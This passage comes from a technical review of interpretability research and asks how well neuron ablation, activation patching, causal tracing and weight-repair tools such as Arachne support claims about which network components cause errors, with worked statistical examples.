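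The two rankings agreed on the top neuron in only one of five models. They agreed on the head in three others, but in Qwen3-8B there was only one head to choose from. Kadir and colleagues compare only the top neurons, so we don't know whether the rankings are similar further down.

Some of the disagreement may be noise. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the final output of all the selected heads at once. The log-probability of the correct answer fell by 0.103 in Qwen3.5-4B, 0.020 in Qwen3.5-9B and 0.000 in the other three models. Some of those three were already almost certain of the answer, which left little room for a drop. If all the selected heads together have so little effect, a single neuron's effect is probably tiny, and the neuron that ranks first may do so by chance on the 120 test examples. The one exact match was in Qwen3.5-4B, where the effect was largest.

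The last column shows that good prediction on held-out examples from the same source, the usual evidence for level 2, did not guarantee good prediction on new data. The new data were 500 internet records from another source and 500 trivia questions. Detectors that used whole heads still reached an AUC of at least 0.971 on them, but the single neurons did worse than guessing in three models.

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed linguistic properties from a model's representations and found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much the model relied on that property.

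### Which neurons beat their matched controls?

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, ran the kind of control that most of the circuit studies lacked. They are a different group from the one that studied Llama's arithmetic. They gave recordings of people describing a picture to audio-language models, which accept both speech and text, and asked the models whether each speaker was cognitively healthy or impaired.

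For each answer, the researchers selected the 0.5% of neurons whose activity most favoured speakers whom the model had correctly and confidently given that answer. This produced 24 sets across five models and several kinds of input. If a set supports "healthy", silencing it should push the answers towards "impaired". The researchers silenced each set, then silenced 20 random sets with the same number of neurons in every layer.

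Of the 24 sets of neurons that differed most between the two groups, only 7 had a clearly larger effect on the answer than random sets, so most had no demonstrable special influence. In one model, however, silencing the "healthy" set changed 88% of the correct "healthy" answers to "impaired", compared with 16% for random sets.

The researchers drew another 20 controls for each of the eight sets with the largest effects, matched by layer and also by how often and how strongly the neurons were active. Six of the eight sets still passed, including the four strongest.

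Their test treats each set of neurons as one observation:

$$t = \frac{x - \bar{y}}{s\sqrt{1 + 1/K}}$$

Here $x$ is the effect of the suspected set, and $\bar{y}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the effects of $K$ random sets. Suppose silencing the suspected set raises the probability of "impaired" by 0.25, while silencing each of 20 random sets raises it by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Then $t \approx 2.4$ and $p \approx 0.025$, which would be weak evidence after testing 24 sets.

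Comparing the effects recording by recording instead would give many more observations, but it can't show that the suspect neurons are special. When Zhao, Sun and colleagues tested random sets against each other this way, between 75% and 95% came out as significant. The models give the same output every time, and any two sets of neurons differ slightly in what they do, so with enough recordings the test will find a "significant" difference for almost any set.

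### Passing the controls without fixing anything

The strongest sets in the audio study passed a demanding control, but they would make poor targets for a repair. A uniform shift in every recording's score accounts for 61% to 91% of the effect of silencing the four strongest sets. The model's ranking of speakers by impairment hardly changed (rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.96). Most recordings' scores moved in the same direction, whether the model had been right or wrong about them.

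These sets therefore behave much like unit C in the invented cat example. Silencing one would correct some errors in one direction and create new ones in the other. The same interventions left the models' predictions of a speaker's gender unchanged, so the effect was not general damage. Three of the four strongest sets also had a significant effect on a second collection of recordings.

The study also shows why prediction is weak evidence about the role of a particular part. A linear classifier trained on the selected neurons' activations recognised impairment with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.97, better than the models' own answers (0.67 to 0.84), but classifiers trained on random neurons did almost as well. Nearly all parts of the models carried information about impairment, but only a few sets of neurons could change the answer much more than chance.

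### Neurons behind fabricated citations

Language models often invent references when asked for them. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) studied this natural error in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, looking for the neurons responsible in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They had the model write references on computer science topics from memory and checked each one's title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a publication's identifying code).

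For each field, they fitted a classifier that predicts an error from the contribution of each of 1.77 million neurons. They repeated this on 20 random half-samples and kept the neurons that the classifier counted as evidence of an error in more than 60% of the samples. This left between 30 neurons (for DOI) and 224 (for title). When they ran the same procedure on scrambled labels as a control, no neuron reached the threshold. The association is therefore unlikely to be an accident of searching through so many neurons.

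The researchers then multiplied the activations of these neurons by 0, 2 or 4. The table gives the accuracy of the field whose neurons they changed:

| Field | No change | Suspects silenced | Random neurons silenced | Suspects doubled | Suspects quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% | 73.2% | 4.7% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% | 40.6% | 27.7% |
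| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% | 47.4% | 38.1% |

Chen and colleagues say that silencing the neurons improves performance across fields. But compared with leaving the neurons alone, silencing them clearly helped with titles and authors, made almost no difference to DOIs, and lowered performance on years and venues. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so a gain of six points means about six references.

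The comparison with random neurons looks better, because silencing the suspects gave higher accuracy than silencing random neurons in four of the five fields. But silencing random neurons lowered accuracy in every field, so a set can beat this control just by lowering accuracy less, as the suspects did for years. The random sets also matched the suspects only in number, not in layer or activity. The study reports $p = 0.062$ for the comparison, but with only five fields, the test could hardly have given a convincing result. Even if all five had favoured the suspects, $p$ would have been 1/32, or about 0.031.

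Amplification did reach that limit, since accuracy fell on all five fields, but Chen and colleagues did not amplify random neurons for comparison. Quadrupling the title neurons also reduced author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%, which suggests that the model's recall of references broke down altogether. Quadrupling the DOI neurons had the most specific effect, lowering DOI accuracy by 16.5 points and raising accuracy on the other four fields.

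So the study reaches level 3 for some fields, most clearly for DOI when amplified. It does not reach level 4.

### Values outside the normal range

The title neurons also show the risk of pushing a network outside its normal range. Doubling their activations lowered performance by only three points, but quadrupling them destroyed nearly all of it.

Setting a neuron to zero can also push values in the next layer outside their normal range. Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 8 and 10, and the next layer subtracts 9 to pick out the small differences. The result is normally between −1 and 1, but setting the neuron to zero makes it −9. Setting the neuron to its average of 9 makes the result 0, which removes only the information about how this input differs from others.

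The venue neurons may be an example. Silencing them completely lowered venue accuracy by six points, to the same level as silencing random neurons, while halving their activations left it almost unchanged at 41.1%. Chen and colleagues think that they found the right neurons and that complete removal was too disruptive. But the figures fit equally well with these neurons having no special role in venue errors, since halving their activations did not reduce the errors either. Testing several intervention strengths on both the venue neurons and the random controls would help distinguish these explanations.

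### Parts that make up for a loss

A network can also compensate for a missing component. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues removed attention layers from a language model and found that later layers partly made up for the loss, which they called the Hydra effect. Khemais points out that an ablation therefore measures a component's importance after the network has partly compensated for its removal. Khemais also cites newer work by Gong and colleagues, who found that backup components in nine models became active only after an ablation and distorted estimates of importance.

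Ablation can understate a unit's role even if nothing compensates. Take the cat score minus the dog score. On a misread cat, two units each contribute −2 and the rest of the network contributes 1, so the total is −3 and the answer is "dog". On a correctly read cat, the two units contribute 2 each and the total is 5. These invented numbers give the following results on the misread cat:

| Intervention | Calculation | Answer |
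|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 2 − 2 = −3 | Dog |
| Remove one unit | 1 − 2 = −1 | Dog |
| Patch one unit from the correctly read cat | 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 | Cat |
| Remove both units | 1 | Cat |

Someone who removed the two units one at a time would conclude that neither matters, while someone who patched them one at a time would conclude that each is enough to correct the answer. Khemais proves that such cases can arise with any number of units from two up. It is therefore sensible to remove suspect units together as well as separately, though the number of combinations grows quickly.

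### A patch that opens an unused route

Researchers often patch along a feature's direction instead of replacing a whole unit. This can change the output by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose a layer has two units, neither of which plays any part in telling cats from dogs. Unit U is −1 on cats and 1 on dogs, but its outgoing weights are zero. Unit V would raise the dog score if it were active, but it is 0 on every photograph.

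Patching U from a dog into a cat does nothing, and neither does patching V. Now patch the direction $d$ that combines them equally:

$$a' = a_{\mathrm{cat}} + \big((a_{\mathrm{dog}} - a_{\mathrm{cat}})\cdot d\big)\,d, \qquad d = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1)$$

The cat's activations change from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The difference in U has activated V, which raises the dog score. The direction therefore appears to carry the distinction between cats and dogs, even though V never varies on real photographs.

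Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* and found examples in language models completing sentences with a person's name and recalling facts. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that good explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, and that the examples came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Whoever is right about the definition, it is easy to check whether the patched activations look like any that occur on real inputs. Here they don't, because V is never 1 on a real input.

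### Several circuits for the same behaviour

After finding important heads in each model, Kadir and colleagues ran a second search that removed heads cumulatively, each time choosing the head whose removal did the most further damage. Removing the resulting set harmed the models as much as removing the original 20 heads, but the two sets had only three to five heads in common.

This overlap is a little less surprising than it sounds, because the second search stopped at ten heads or fewer. The Jaccard similarity between the two sets was at most 0.20. With five shared heads, that implies a second set of ten, since $5/(20 + 10 - 5) = 0.20$, so half of its heads were also in the first set. Removing either set did the same damage, though, even with the other half of the second set being different. Both searches show that removing certain heads is enough to disrupt the task, but not that either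 list is *the* circuit or that a head missing from it is uninvolved.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on the same tasks. In its circuit-finding test, the best methods estimated the effects of edges or learned which ones to keep. In another test, which looks for the part of an activation that represents a particular variable, features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons. The benchmark makes it harder for a method to look good because of a convenient example. A high score shows that a method can find the parts a task depends on, but not that it can find what makes the model fail.

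### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found almost no connection between where an intervention located a behaviour and the best place to change it. They tested this on 652 facts that the language model GPT-J knew. The result is now three years old and concerns a fairly small model, but it still affects how researchers interpret edits.

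They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original activations in a few adjacent layers and sees how much of the probability comes back:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{restored}} - p_{\mathrm{noised}}}{p_{\mathrm{original}} - p_{\mathrm{noised}}}$$

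If restoring layers 4 to 8 brought the probability back to 0.462, the effect there would be 0.5.

Next, Hase and colleagues used an editing method called ROME, which changes the weights of a single layer, to make the model give a false answer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13).

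Tracing predicted little about ROME's success partly because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so most layers had hardly any failures to predict. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or reinforcing it. In those tests, the choice of layer left much more of the variation unexplained, and tracing still explained at most another 3.2 percentage points.

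Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up across many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. In their view, tracing shows where the information is during a run, which is a different question from where an edit is effective. They don't conclude that the tracing results are wrong.

Makelov and colleagues argued for a more specific explanation in the same year: an edit like ROME's can work through the kind of unused route described above, which would let it succeed even in layers that play little part in recalling the fact. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) gave an example in which the best edits at randomly chosen places changed a model's behaviour as effectively as adjusting the whole model. But Guo, Syed and colleagues had found in 2024 that edits held up better under rephrased questions and attempts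 to retrain the old fact when they were limited to the components that look up the fact.

Successfully correcting an error at a suspected layer is weak evidence that the error arose there, unless the same correction fails or does more harm at other layers. How well the correction works on new inputs may distinguish the layers better than whether it works at all.

### Arachne and the cats called dogs

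A lasting repair is the hardest test, because the change has to work on new inputs without someone choosing a value for each one. Pruning came close to a lasting repair in networks with planted triggers, and removing gender features corrected most of the errors in the biography classifier. *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) describes an earlier tool, Arachne, which attempted to repair ordinary confusions between classes by changing a few weights without retraining the network.

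Arachne considers only the weights that lead into the output layer. It gives each weight two scores on the misclassified images: how strongly the loss would respond to a change in the weight, and how much the weight contributes to the output (the weight times the activation it multiplies). It keeps the weights that no other candidate beats on both scores. A search algorithm then tries many combinations of new values for them and looks for the highest

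$$\text{fitness} = \frac{N_{\mathrm{patched}} + 1}{L_{\mathrm{neg}} + 1} + \frac{N_{\mathrm{intact}} + 1}{L_{\mathrm{pos}} + 1}$$

where $N_{\mathrm{patched}}$ is the number of misclassified images that are now correct, $N_{\mathrm{intact}}$ is the number of correct images that are still correct, and $L_{\mathrm{neg}}$ and $L_{\mathrm{pos}}$ are the network's losses on the two groups.

In one test, Sohn and colleagues tried to correct a single misclassified image, with 30 attempts for each of three networks. Arachne succeeded in 20%, 63% and 37% of attempts, while changing randomly chosen weights never succeeded. The comparison is not quite fair, because the random version changed one weight per misclassified image, so only one here, while Arachne could choose several from a shortlist of 20. A version that picked one weight by the first score alone is a better match for the random version.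 It succeeded in 27% of attempts on traffic signs and 20% on CIFAR-10, so the choice of weight matters.

The most common error in Sohn and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was classifying cats as dogs. They gave Arachne five of these misclassified images, along with 200 correctly classified images of all kinds. The number of cats classified as dogs fell by an average of 27.5% on the training images and 21.3% on the test images, so Arachne's change to the network affected many more cats than the five it was based on.

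The intervention also made the network call more dogs cats. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this offset the benefit. Calling cats dogs was the most common confusion, and the second most common had 517 training images, so a 27.5% reduction means at least 142 fewer cats called dogs. But accuracy on the 50,000 training images rose by only 0.13 percentage points, or about 65 images. New errors, mostly on images of dogs, therefore offset more than half of the benefit. Test accuracy rose from 69.99% to 70.07%, a net gain of eight images in 10,000.

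Sohn and colleagues also measured the share of the 200 correctly classified images that each repair broke, which was 0.00. A sample of 200 from ten classes contains only about 20 dogs, too few to reveal the damage, so new errors have to be counted in the class where they are most likely.

This repair is permanent and works on new images, but it mostly moves the boundary between cats and dogs. It also can't show where the confusion arises, because Arachne doesn't analyze earlier layers. Sohn and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and present the tool as a stopgap for users who care more about one class than another. For CIFAR-10's second most common confusion, retraining on the same images corrected 75% of the chosen images, compared with 44% for Arachne. But only 20% of the retraining attempts corrected at least one image without breaking any of the 200 that were already correct, compared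 with 80% of Arachne's attempts. Later repair tools such as *NeuRecover* (2022), which uses a network's training history, were designed to limit this kind of damage.

### What a convincing study would look like

Suppose a research group wants to show that 40 units cause a network to call cats dogs. The group should choose the units using one set of photographs and, before looking at any others, write down which units it will change, how, and by how much. A pattern found in one set of cases can weaken in the next. In Khemais's first 14 tests, the size of an interaction cleanly separated the cases where the theory worked from those where it didn't, but in the next 25, only a general trend remained.

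The group would then silence the suspect units on new photographs, preferably from another source, and repeat this with many control sets matched by layer and activity. The number of control sets limits the strength of the result. If silencing the suspect units has a larger effect than silencing any of the $K$ control sets, a simple ranking test gives $p = 1/(K+1)$, which is about 0.048 for 20 control sets. A group that tests ten sets of suspect units and corrects for multiple testing needs $p \leq 0.005$, and so at least 199 control sets for each. It should also run its selection procedure on scrambled labels and silence the units selected.

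One more comparison would deal with the problem in the audio study and in Arachne. The group could leave all the units alone and add a constant to every cat score, chosen to correct as many cats as silencing the suspects does. Invented results might look like this:

| Change | Misread cats corrected (of 400) | Dogs newly called cats (of 1,000) | Other new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected units silenced | 180 | 12 | 8 |
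| Matched controls silenced (average) | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Constant added to the cat score | 180 | 140 | 5 |

Intervening on the suspect units corrects twelve times as many cats as intervening on the controls, with about the same number of new errors. It also causes far fewer errors on dogs than the constant does, so the effect isn't just a general preference for "cat", which changing the threshold would also produce.

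To guard against the other problems, the group could repeat the test twice, once with the units set to their average values and once with values patched in from cat photographs the network classified correctly. If silencing the units has no effect, the group should try removing them together with units that might replace them. Finally, it could make the change permanent and count the errors in each class on unused photographs. These checks use existing methods, and for an image classifier of ordinary size, they would mostly add computing time.
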